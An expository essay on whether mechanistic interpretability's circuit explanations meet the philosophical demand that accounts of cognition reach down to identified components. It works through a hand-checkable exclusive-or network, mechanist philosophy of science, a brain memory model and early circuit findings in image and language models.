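# Can machine learning systems be explained by their circuits? The demand for mechanistic explanation of cognition

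## What a circuit is and what it would have to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers, to work out how the network produces its outputs. Many of the field's findings describe circuits, which are small sets of parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. The idea and a dispute about it both come from neuroscience, where researchers have long explained behaviour by circuits of nerve cells.

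In 2026 Samuel Gershman, a professor of psychology at Harvard University, put that dispute to eight neuroscientists in *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on how neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping methods. He asked whether circuit mapping is an adequate explanatory framework for deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) and for neuroscience. Gershman doubts that it is for either, partly because finding a complete circuit can require more experiments than anyone could run. Others hold that an account of a cognitive capacity is complete only when it can be traced down to identified components and their connections. Judging between these views requires knowing what a circuit is and what it would have to explain.

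### A network small enough to check by hand

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next.

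Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A training program sets the weights by strengthening connections when the network gets an answer right and weakening them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over, as the computer scientist David Bau described it to Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Because nobody chooses the weights of a large network by hand, even its makers find it hard to understand how the finished network works.

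Exclusive-or is a good first case. It is the logical function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute it, because if each input alone brings the total up to 1, both together push it higher still. Two neurons and an output are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
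| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Six weights and two biases define the whole network, and they are enough to calculate every output by hand. The network also has a natural interpretation. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is above zero only when both inputs are on, and the output then subtracts 2 to cancel the count.

Two experiments would test that reading, and researchers run versions of both on real models. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. Setting h2 to zero changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The network still gets three cases right and fails only when both inputs are on, as the reading implies. But the result depends on how researchers neutralise the component. Some substitute its average activation instead of zero. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25,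 and fixing h2 at that value gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are wrong.

*Patching* means replacing a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give h2 the value 0 that it had on (0, 1), the output changes from 0 to 2. If we instead put the 1 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the output is −1, which the intact network doesn't produce on any of its four inputs. h2 now has its value for (1, 1) while h1 has its value for (0, 1), and it isn't obvious what we can learn about exclusive-or from this hybrid state.

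### Transformers, features and circuits

Large language models are much bigger networks with a particular layout, the *transformer*. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe what follows as a running total. Each layer computes something from the total so far and adds the result back in, first through an attention module and then through a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. If h₀ stands for the initial numbers, then after ℓ layers the total is

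h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Researchers like this structure because they can split a sum into its terms and examine what each one contributed. But the terms aren't independent, since each layer computes its term from the running total of the earlier layers.

An attention module consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel and move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The better token A's query matches token B's key, the more of B's value the head adds at A's position. The MLP handles each position separately. Like the exclusive-or network, it computes weighted sums, applies a function such as ReLU, and then takes weighted sums of the results.

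In the small network, each hidden neuron has one function that a person can name. Neurons in large networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features must share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which no neuron means anything in particular by itself, but neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread.

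Researchers therefore use the notion of a *feature*, a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, often as a direction across many neurons. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour. They also warn that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

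Researchers do not yet agree on the basic part of a circuit, and it may still turn out to be the single neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that bad tools are largely why neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported. A well-known neuron in an image model responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects, which also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Those neurons may also have minor meanings, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron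 does.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a graph whose nodes are either features or components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers use the word for two different kinds of claim. Some look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of queries. Others trace how features led to the output on a single query, which is a much narrower result. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit is the entire network. For a large model the claim is stronger, because it implies that most of the rest of the network can be left out.

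### Mechanisms and levels of description

Whether a circuit explains anything depends on what we expect of an explanation. Philosophers of science have an account of mechanisms that specifies a phenomenon, the parts of the system that produces it, the activities of those parts, and their organisation. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) treats this kind of modelling as central to explanation in systems neuroscience. The small network fits this account easily. The phenomenon is exclusive-or, and the parts are two hidden neurons and an output. The parts add, cut off at zero and subtract, and they are organised so that both hidden neurons feed the output, with opposite signs.

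A mechanism differs from a heap in that its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains in any order, with a mantle clock, whose parts are not interchangeable. The exclusive-or network resembles the clock, because swapping its two output weights changes its outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, −2, −2 and −3.

A mechanism also has to consist of causes. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm without explaining it. Gershman's example is L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. A program might well use the headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms have eased, yet taking a painkiller for the headache should not bring those symptoms back. Gershman draws on a view from current statistics and machine learning that a causal explanation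 just is a prediction that still holds under such interventions. He adds that finding out which predictions hold requires measuring and manipulating the parts.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the matching definition of a cause. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. Ablation and patching are such interventions. Probing, a common alternative, is not. In probing, a researcher trains a second program to read some property off a network's activations, and success shows only that the information is present. In the small network, h1 equals 1 exactly when the right answer is 1, so a suitable probe could read exclusive-or off h1 alone with perfect accuracy. Deleting h2, however, makes the network itself get (1, 1) wrong, because the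 output neuron cannot compute the right answer from h1 alone, even though the information is still there.

One mechanism also admits several descriptions. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs (the mathematical function it computes), the algorithm by which it does so, and the implementation in physical hardware. For the small network the task is exclusive-or, the algorithm is "count the inputs that are on and take away two if both are", and the implementation is whatever the chip does when it runs the sums. A second network shows why the distinction matters:

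h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This one also computes exclusive-or, so the two networks are identical at the level of the task. Its algorithm is different, because it measures how far apart the inputs are. Given the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, which are not in the table, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. Someone who knew only the task could not have predicted which network would return which value.

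*Level of description* in this sense is independent of size. The single neuron h2 has a task (to signal that both inputs are on), an algorithm (add, subtract one, cut off at zero) and an implementation in transistors. A data centre also has an implementation-level description. Philosophers of mechanism also speak of levels when they break a whole into parts and those parts into smaller parts. Memory, for instance, divides into encoding, storage and retrieval, each with parts of its own. These levels usually track physical scale, and people who argue about whether explanation belongs at a "higher level" sometimes switch between the two meanings.

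### What an explanation adds to the weights

The weights of the exclusive-or network are already enough to predict its output on any input, even one nobody has tried. The same holds for a large language model, given enough computing time. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write such a model as a single giant mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They call it a fallacy to suppose that redescribing a model as "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" settles any question about its causal mechanisms.

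One answer to what is missing is brevity. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues for this with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reduces a nerve impulse to four variables, few enough for a person to work through in their head. But brevity matters little for the small network, because its four-row table is as short as any theory of it. There, the explanation is useful for a different kind of question, such as why the last weight is −2 and not −1. A weight of −2 cancels the count completely when both inputs are on. With −1, the count would drop only from 2 to 1, and the network would compute ordinary "or". A person who had only the numbers would have to try each change to learn its effect, but understanding the mechanism lets them predict the effect and explain it.

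The explanation also need not be elegant. The same Transmitter essay describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of planetary orbits simulated from Newton's laws. The model predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the gravitational forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law of gravitation they implied changed with the portion of the data examined. The essay concludes that the model had assembled a patchwork of rules of thumb. If so, a correct circuit account of that transformer would describe those rules and not include the law of gravitation.

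### Which capacities count as cognition

Cognition here means capacities such as remembering, inferring and planning, rather than simple functions such as exclusive-or. People readily attribute these capacities to brains but dispute whether artificial networks have them. The dispute is partly about evidence. Millière and Buckner discuss theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic tests of recognising another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the test items that kept the required inference the same, and performance fell sharply.

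Models have improved enormously since then, but better scores don't remove the difficulty. A psychologist who designs a test for people relies on assumptions about how people solve it, and a network might reach the same score by other means, such as patterns picked up from its training text. Failing a test doesn't establish that a model lacks the capacity, either. Linguists routinely attribute human slips to limits of memory or attention rather than to a lack of grammar, and a model that stumbles on a reworded question might likewise have the capacity but fail for another reason. Millière and Buckner conclude that serious research on what models can do has to look at how they process information. A circuit account would therefore have to explain a capacity and help decide whether the model has it.

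## The demand that explanations of cognition reach down to the components

Bence Ölveczky, a biologist at Harvard University, began his career studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. As he recalls in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), he could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and see how a complex computation broke up into simpler operations, each explained by the properties of the neurons and their connections. These explanations met the component requirement because they reached down to identified components and connections. Ölveczky then moved to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and found that complex behaviours were hard to explain in this way.

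According to Gershman's essay in The Transmitter, such explanations in neuroscience usually describe a module of neurons that excite and inhibit one another to compute some function. His example is the ability to hold the eyes still. Researchers attribute it to neurons connected in loops that form a line attractor, a network whose activity can settle at any point along a line. Each point corresponds to an eye position.

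Pulvermüller, Garagnani and Wennekers (2014), in *Thinking in circuits*, explain why they want more than a map of which brain area does what, though such a map would be easier to obtain. Kepler described the path of Mars precisely but could not explain it in terms of gravitation and mass. Similarly, neurologists know that damage to the upper temporal lobe impairs language, but not why language depends on that area. Simulations don't automatically provide the explanation. In one model of language, the designers labelled a layer as the brain's centre for combining meanings, damaged it, and found that the model then had trouble with meaning. Pulvermüller and his co-authors point out that this is close to circular, because the designers had built the fact to be explained into the model.

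### How engineers understand a computer

In *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, L. Andrew Coward (2024) thinks that cognition in general can be explained down to the level of components, because people already explain machines about as intricate as a brain this way. He puts the number of synapses in a human brain (the junctions through which one neuron influences another) at around 10¹⁵. The largest computing systems can have a similar number of transistors, the small switches that make up a chip. Yet engineers can relate what such a system does for its user to what its transistors do, and they can alter the transistor network to make the system do something else.

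Engineers understand a personal computer through a hierarchy of descriptions, rather than by picturing 10¹⁵ transistors at once. At the top are a few modules, such as the processor, the memory and the interfaces to the keyboard and screen. A person can follow a whole operation, from a keypress to a letter on the screen, as an exchange between these modules. This description is short but approximate. For more precision, the engineer looks inside one module at its integrated circuits, then at progressively smaller parts: sections, cells, logic gates and finally transistors. Each step down adds accuracy, but also so much information that the engineer can think about only a smaller piece of the operation. To see how the pieces fit together, the engineer has to go back up a level.

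Coward argues that this works because computers meet certain conditions, one of which is a modular hierarchy. If every feature of a computer had its own hardware, engineers could change one feature without disturbing the others, but the machine would be enormous. Features therefore share modules, and each module handles a group of similar processes. But a change to a shared module can upset every feature that uses it, and the effects spread further the more information modules exchange. Designers try to keep most of this exchange inside modules, which is also why a high-level description can omit a module's interior. Modules do not match features one to one. Displaying a letter, for example, takes many modules, each of which serves many other features.

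Higher-level descriptions must also be more approximate, and engineers have to control what they leave out. Coward contrasts this with dynamical-systems models of the brain, which apply differential equations to large groups of neurons and treat the neurons in each group as more or less identical. These models have reproduced the brain's electrical rhythms and their changes during seizures and anaesthesia, but Coward says none has modelled a specific cognitive process. Engineers use such equations for a computer's heat flow and electrical noise, but not to design its features, because those depend on exactly how its transistors are connected, and one wrong connection can cause a fault.

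Finally, the same types of process have to appear at every level. A computer has two types, instructions and the reading or writing of data. A high-level instruction is a combination of smaller instructions, reads and writes, which are themselves built from smaller ones in the same way. Translation between human languages is difficult because a concept in one may have no exact counterpart in another. Engineers avoid this difficulty by using the same two concepts at every level.

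Coward argues that natural selection put brains under pressures comparable to those on computers, though he does not believe that brains work like computers. An animal that needs fewer neurons for the same behaviour has an advantage, and so does one that can learn something new without losing what it already knew. He thinks these pressures produced a modular hierarchy in the brain too. The cortex contains about 150 areas, the areas contain columns, the columns contain pyramidal neurons (which he treats as the cortex's basic detectors), and each neuron has branches that carry synapses. Connections are denser within each unit than between neighbouring units.

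In Coward's account, the brain detects *conditions* and *recommends* behaviours instead of using instructions and data. A condition is a pattern in the information coming from the senses or from the brain itself. Detecting a condition adds weight in favour of several behaviours at once, rather than triggering a behaviour as an instruction would. The behaviour with the greatest total weight goes ahead.

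### Following a memory down to the synapses

Coward's worked example is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events. A person has a traffic accident, and someone later asks, "What happened at your traffic accident?" At the highest level, the account involves four brain structures. The cortex detects conditions. The basal ganglia add up the recommendations and select a behaviour. Many of these behaviours are transfers of information between cortical areas, which the thalamus carries out. The hippocampus manages changes to the conditions that the cortex can detect.

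Much about an accident is new, so fewer cortical columns than usual detect anything. When the number of active columns falls below a threshold, the hippocampus makes some columns respond to a wider range of circumstances, and the hippocampal system records which columns were active together. To recall the accident, the brain has to reactivate much of that group without the original sights and sounds.

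The words of the question first activate conditions in the auditory cortex. Those conditions recommend activating visual conditions that have often been active at the same time as the words. The resulting seed population is a kind of average over past experience of traffic and accidents, and is too general to support a description of this accident. But the seed also recommends activating columns that were active alongside it during some earlier period of change. The new population is more like the one from the day of the accident, and may be enough for the person to start talking about the accident.

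One level down, the account explains how the hippocampus picks columns to change. Inputs to a column arrive in layer IV, which feeds layers II and III, which feed the output layers V and VI. If a column's middle layers are active while its output layers are silent, the column is close to responding, and a slight change will be enough to make it respond. Cortical areas next to the hippocampus collect this information, and the hippocampus sends signals back to suitable columns. Recall uses some of the same connections. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the thalamus. When they relax this inhibition, the thalamus lets the seed population's activity through to the hippocampal areas, and later lets the response back into the cortex.

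"Letting activity through" can also be described in terms of single neurons. The effect of one nerve impulse on its target peaks after about 2 milliseconds and then fades, so impulses from two neurons hardly reinforce each other unless they arrive within about 5 milliseconds. An active group of neurons usually fires at scattered times, so it mostly fails to set off its targets. When the thalamus imposes a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second on the group, the impulses bunch together and the targets are much more likely to fire.

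Synapses are the lowest level. A pyramidal neuron fires when the weights of its active synapses add up to more than a threshold, so the weights determine which condition it detects, and widening that condition means strengthening synapses. A recommendation is also a synaptic weight, between a pyramidal neuron and a neuron in the basal ganglia that corresponds to one behaviour.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a neuron has a threshold of 3.5 and four synapses of weight 1, so it fires when all four inputs are active but not when only three are. If the hippocampus adds an input of 1 while three are active, the total is 4 and the neuron fires. Firing strengthens the synapses that were just active, say to 1.2 each. The same three inputs now add up to 3.6 and can fire the neuron without the hippocampus. All four inputs add up to 4.6, so the neuron still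 responds to everything it responded to before. In Coward's account, these increases in weight fade unless other signals, some from dopamine neurons, prolong them.

The account also has testable consequences. Coward proposes that the cerebellum stores often-used sequences of steps, including those for recall. If so, a person with cerebellar damage should still be able to recall events, but the basal ganglia would have to select each step separately.

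The chain is impressive, but much of it is Coward's own theory. He takes the two process types from his earlier writings, which go back to 1990, and relies on the same work for the claim that any system that learns a complex mix of behaviours will tend towards this architecture. He offers the memory example as an illustration and reports no experiment that tests it as a whole. In his vocabulary, the neuron h2 in the previous section's exclusive-or network "detects the condition" that both inputs are on, and its output weight of −2 is a "recommendation" against answering 1. Almost any network of weighted sums and thresholds can be described this way, so it is weak evidence for the brain's real divisions that brains can be too. The general argument does not depend on the two types, however. It requires some dependable way of translating between levels, and a shared vocabulary is only one such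 way.

### What philosophers of mechanism ask for

Philosophers came to a similar demand by asking what separates good explanations from bad ones. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have generally preferred to describe how scientists use the term rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions. The definition is therefore loose, and mechanists have needed further criteria for deciding what belongs to a mechanism.

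The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the question of how children develop the capacity to recall events from the question of how people encode memories. Both call for mechanisms, but answering the first requires a history, while answering the second requires identifying the parts that encode memories now. A neural network's history is its training, whereas a circuit is meant to explain how the trained network works.

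Carl Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is *mutual manipulability*. Researchers have good grounds for calling a part a component if they can change the whole by intervening on the part, and can change the part by intervening on the whole. In the exclusive-or network, h2 meets both conditions. Setting it to zero changes the answer on (1, 1), and changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes h2 from 0 to 1. The computer's power supply meets only the first condition, because cutting it stops the network but changing the inputs doesn't affect it. A third hidden neuron that responded to x1 but had an output weight of zero would meet only the second, because it would change with the inputs but removing it wouldn't change the answer.

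A trained weight can pass only half of the mutual manipulability test. Altering the weight can change what the network computes, but changing the input changes h2 and not the weight. This need not disqualify weights, because defenders of mutual manipulability offer it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that the idea is incoherent. They argue that a whole consists of its parts, so anyone who intervenes on the whole is already intervening on some of the parts, and the two directions of the test are not separate causal experiments. Mechanists are still arguing about how to repair the test.

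In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver extended the demand to mathematical models with what they called the model-to-mechanism mapping rule. The variables of an explanatory model have to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables have to correspond to causal relations between the components. The formula y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives exclusive-or correctly for all four pairs of inputs. It does not explain the small network under this rule, because no part of that network multiplies its inputs together. The formula y = h1 − 2·h2 does meet the rule. (*Explanatory models in neuroscience* proposes a revised version that allows more abstraction.)

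Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver made the corresponding claim about psychology in the same year. Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones, as in the earlier example of memory. Piccinini and Craver argue that such a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. It can be correct and useful, but it is incomplete until someone fills in the missing structures. Many people reject this. One is the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who told the podcaster Jim Rutt that neurons and circuits are no more the ultimate explanatory object than subatomic particles are. He and David Barack have contrasted a circuit-based view of cognition with one based on whole populations of neurons.

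*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) holds the strictest version of the demand, that a mechanism must include both an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out. Suppose researchers find four brain regions whose activity tracks the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of speech. They stimulate each region, find that only its own function suffers directly, and work out the order in which the regions act. They now have what van Bree calls a causal pathway, but not yet a mechanism, because they can't say how the neurons in those regions produce the meaning of "dog" rather than "cat". By the same standard, a list of attention heads whose removal breaks some behaviour of a language model is at best a causal pathway until someone says what each head computes.

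Van Bree would judge understanding by what people can do with it, because the feeling of insight is unreliable. Researchers who know how a system's parts interact should be able to change those parts so that the system computes something else, or at least predict from the state of the parts what it will compute. The prediction has to be based on the mechanism, so predicting a storm from a falling barometer does not count.

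### Why more detail is not always better

Critics often take this demand to mean that the best explanation is the most detailed one, which many mechanists deny. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, shows why the dispute matters by comparing several models of the same capacity, a neuron's ability to release neurotransmitters (chemical signals) from one end when neurotransmitters reach the other.

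The textbook model explains neurotransmitter release in terms of molecules. Neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell membrane, the channels open, and charged sodium atoms rush in. The resulting voltage change opens further channels along the neuron until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. A rival model might describe the same neuron atom by atom. It would be true and involve real causes, but it would be too complicated to write out, and hardly any biologist would prefer it. Franklin-Hall calls this excess of detail a zooming error. Some mechanists think that even "sodium rushes in" can be too specific, and that the better explanation mentions only the change in voltage.

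Coward's engineers have the same attitude and go down to transistors only for the piece of the system they are working on. Van Bree likewise gives the smallest scale no special status. The engine, drivetrain, steering and brakes explain how a car drives, and they remain a good mechanism even though the engine has mechanisms of its own. The component requirement does rule out a high-level description that nobody could connect to the parts at all.

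A model of how monkeys judge the direction of moving dots illustrates a mechanism at a middle scale. Neurons in one visual area respond to leftward or rightward motion. Neurons in a second area add up the difference between the two signals over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the monkey looks toward the side it has chosen. According to van Bree, the model predicted the animals' choices, reaction times and neural activity. It specifies an algorithm and the groups of neurons that carry it out, but doesn't give each neuron a separate role. This is in some tension with Coward's doubts about group-level models, although he was criticizing models that treat neurons as interchangeable, and the groups here have distinct functions.

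Pulvermüller and colleagues also look for the units of thought at an intermediate level. They propose that these units are cell assemblies, sets of neurons more strongly connected to one another than to other neurons. Estimates of their size range from hundreds of cells to about 100,000, and the cells can be far apart in the cortex. When enough neurons in an assembly become active, most of the rest follow, and the activity can then circulate for a while, which would let the brain hold something in memory.

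But mechanists who reject the finest grain need a way to tell which coarser parts are the real ones. Franklin-Hall's most effective example is a model that cuts the neuron into four equal chunks. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitters of its own. The model's causal claims are all true, yet it seems to explain nothing.

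Craver lists four marks of a real component: researchers can detect it with independent methods, they can use it to change other things, it exists under normal conditions, and it has a stable set of properties. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons also have these marks. Researchers can measure a quarter-neuron's properties with ordinary equipment and manipulate it to affect the next one, and it exists in healthy cells. The stability requirement looks more likely to exclude quarter-neurons, because a quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it does. But the property that matters, its capacity to pass the signal on, lasts as long as the neuron works. If mechanists demanded the greatest possible stability, they would end up with fundamental particles, the level they wanted to avoid.

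The same problem arises in artificial networks, where it is easy to calculate. We can describe the exclusive-or network with two new quantities, s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. The output is then y = −0.5·s + 1.5·d, which gives the same answers as before on every input. Researchers could measure s and d and intervene on them by changing both neurons together. Arguing that h1 and h2 are the real parts because they are the neurons would also count against a large part of interpretability research, since features are often directions across several neurons, as s and d are. Mechanists have good reasons for wanting real components, but they have not supplied a rule that always picks them out.

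### Learned systems have no designer

In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist Luigi Petrucco gives a more basic reason to doubt the comparison with computers. He argues that a computer's levels are separate because people engineered them to be. Programmers can write software without thinking about transistors, and an operating system can run on different kinds of hardware. Each level provides a stable interface to the next and hides its own workings, so engineers can redesign one level without changing the others.

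In a nervous system, by contrast, development and learning can change behaviour only by gradually altering how neurons grow, connect and fire, and the animal has to keep functioning meanwhile. It cannot swap in a new visual system with the same interface to everything else. Petrucco thinks artificial networks are similar, because training adjusts their weights gradually and so changes all levels of the system together.

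Petrucco criticizes a well-known experiment that applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, with poor results. He considers it a misleading guide to brains. His objection also applies to Coward. If the translation between a computer's levels works because designers arranged it, a learned system may not have levels that translate so neatly. Coward can answer that his argument relies on natural selection rather than a designer. That may help with brains, but it helps less with language models, whose training doesn't obviously reward an arrangement that makes later changes easy.

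A better reply gives up the neat levels but keeps the demand. A mechanism needs parts that interact according to some rule, but they don't have to sit in separate modules. Van Bree argues that they can be spread across the whole brain and behave partly at random. Gears would still form a mechanism if their teeth were filed down so that each gear turned its neighbour only some of the time.

The lack of separation may even strengthen the case for looking at components. A programmer can ignore transistors because engineers have designed computers to keep transistor-level details from affecting the program. Nobody has done that work for a learned system, so details below the level of the task can affect its behaviour, as they did with the two exclusive-or networks. A description that omits the components is therefore less reliable for a learned system than for a computer.

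Petrucco concedes that probing learned networks reveals far more than probing a chip does. Researchers have found many units in these networks that respond to recognisable things, and they can steer a network's behaviour by changing those units. He thinks this is because gradual learning ties the inside of a system closely to the world it learns about, whereas he considers it mostly pointless to correlate a chip's transistors with what appears on the screen. Even so, he thinks nobody can yet explain a brain or a language model as crisply as a mechanic can explain how turning a key starts an engine. The reply does not answer this part of the objection, because it gives a reason to want an account that reaches the components but no reason to expect that the account will be as orderly as Coward's description of a computer, or short enough for a person to follow.

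### Five requirements

Taken together, these writers ask for five things, although none of them sets out the list in this form.

1. Real components. The parts should have stable properties, and researchers should be able to detect them by more than one method. These are among Craver's marks of a component. A unit that appears under one method of analysis and vanishes under another is suspect, though Franklin-Hall has shown that passing his tests does not settle the matter.

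2. Roles shown by intervention. Changing a part should change the capacity in the way that its supposed role predicts. This comes from Craver's mutual manipulability and from van Bree's test of understanding. Reading a piece of information off a network's activations does not meet it.

3. An organisation that produces the behaviour. The explanation has to show how the activities of the parts lead from the input to the output, as the definition by Machamer and colleagues implies. A list of important parts is not enough.

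4. Translation between levels. Each step of the proposed algorithm should correspond to something that identified components do, and people should be able to move between the two descriptions in both directions. Coward puts the most weight on this, and Kaplan and Craver's mapping rule requires it of mathematical models.

5. Coverage of the whole capacity. Coward's engineers can describe a feature of a computer from end to end, and van Bree wants predictions that hold across a wide range of circumstances. Van Bree also separates the question of whether a mechanism exists from that of how large a part it plays in cognition, and would estimate the latter from the sizes of the effects that many studies find. A circuit might account perfectly for how a language model adds two small numbers and still say little about its arithmetic, if the model handles larger numbers or worded problems by other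 means.

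## The case for circuits: detailed accounts of small networks

In 2020 a group of researchers at OpenAI proposed studying a trained network the way early biologists studied tissue under a microscope, one small part at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They summed up what they had come to believe in three claims:

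1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the *universality* claim.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims "deliberately speculative" and models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

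Their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The photographs that most excite such a neuron contain curves, as do artificial images optimised to excite it. If someone slowly rotates one of the photographs, the neuron stops responding and the detector for the next orientation becomes active.

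The circuit behind these neurons is visible in the weights. Each curve detector gets its input from simpler detectors in earlier layers, through small grids of weights. When an earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in its grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve lined up along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation connect through negative weights and suppress the later neuron.

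One member of the team then used this account to set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have failed it. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. They admitted that they did not understand the role of many of its smaller weights.

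Other circuits were less tidy. InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This was an early example of superposition. Olah and colleagues saw that it threatened their programme, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations between those meanings.

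The claims have had mixed success since. The team had only anecdotal evidence for universality, such as curve detectors in four different image models, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still treats it as a hypothesis. Researchers still disagree about the basic unit, as Cammarata's recent return to single neurons shows. The second claim has had the most influence because it gave people something definite to look for.

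### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit that would explain a whole behaviour of a language model, from input to output. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

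A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

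The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. A head *attends* to a token when it gives that token a large weight in the information it collects.

| Group of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal where the repeated name was |
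| Induction heads | Give a similar signal by another route, attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
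| Backup name mover heads | Replace the name movers when these are knocked out |

The researchers found the groups by working backwards from the output with a method they called *path patching*. They paired each sentence with a version that contained three unrelated names, so that nothing in it favoured "Mary" or "John". Then they ran the original sentence but replaced one head's activity with its activity on the altered version, only along the direct path to a chosen destination. The heads in between kept their original activity, so any fall in the logit difference was due to that head's direct effect on the destination.

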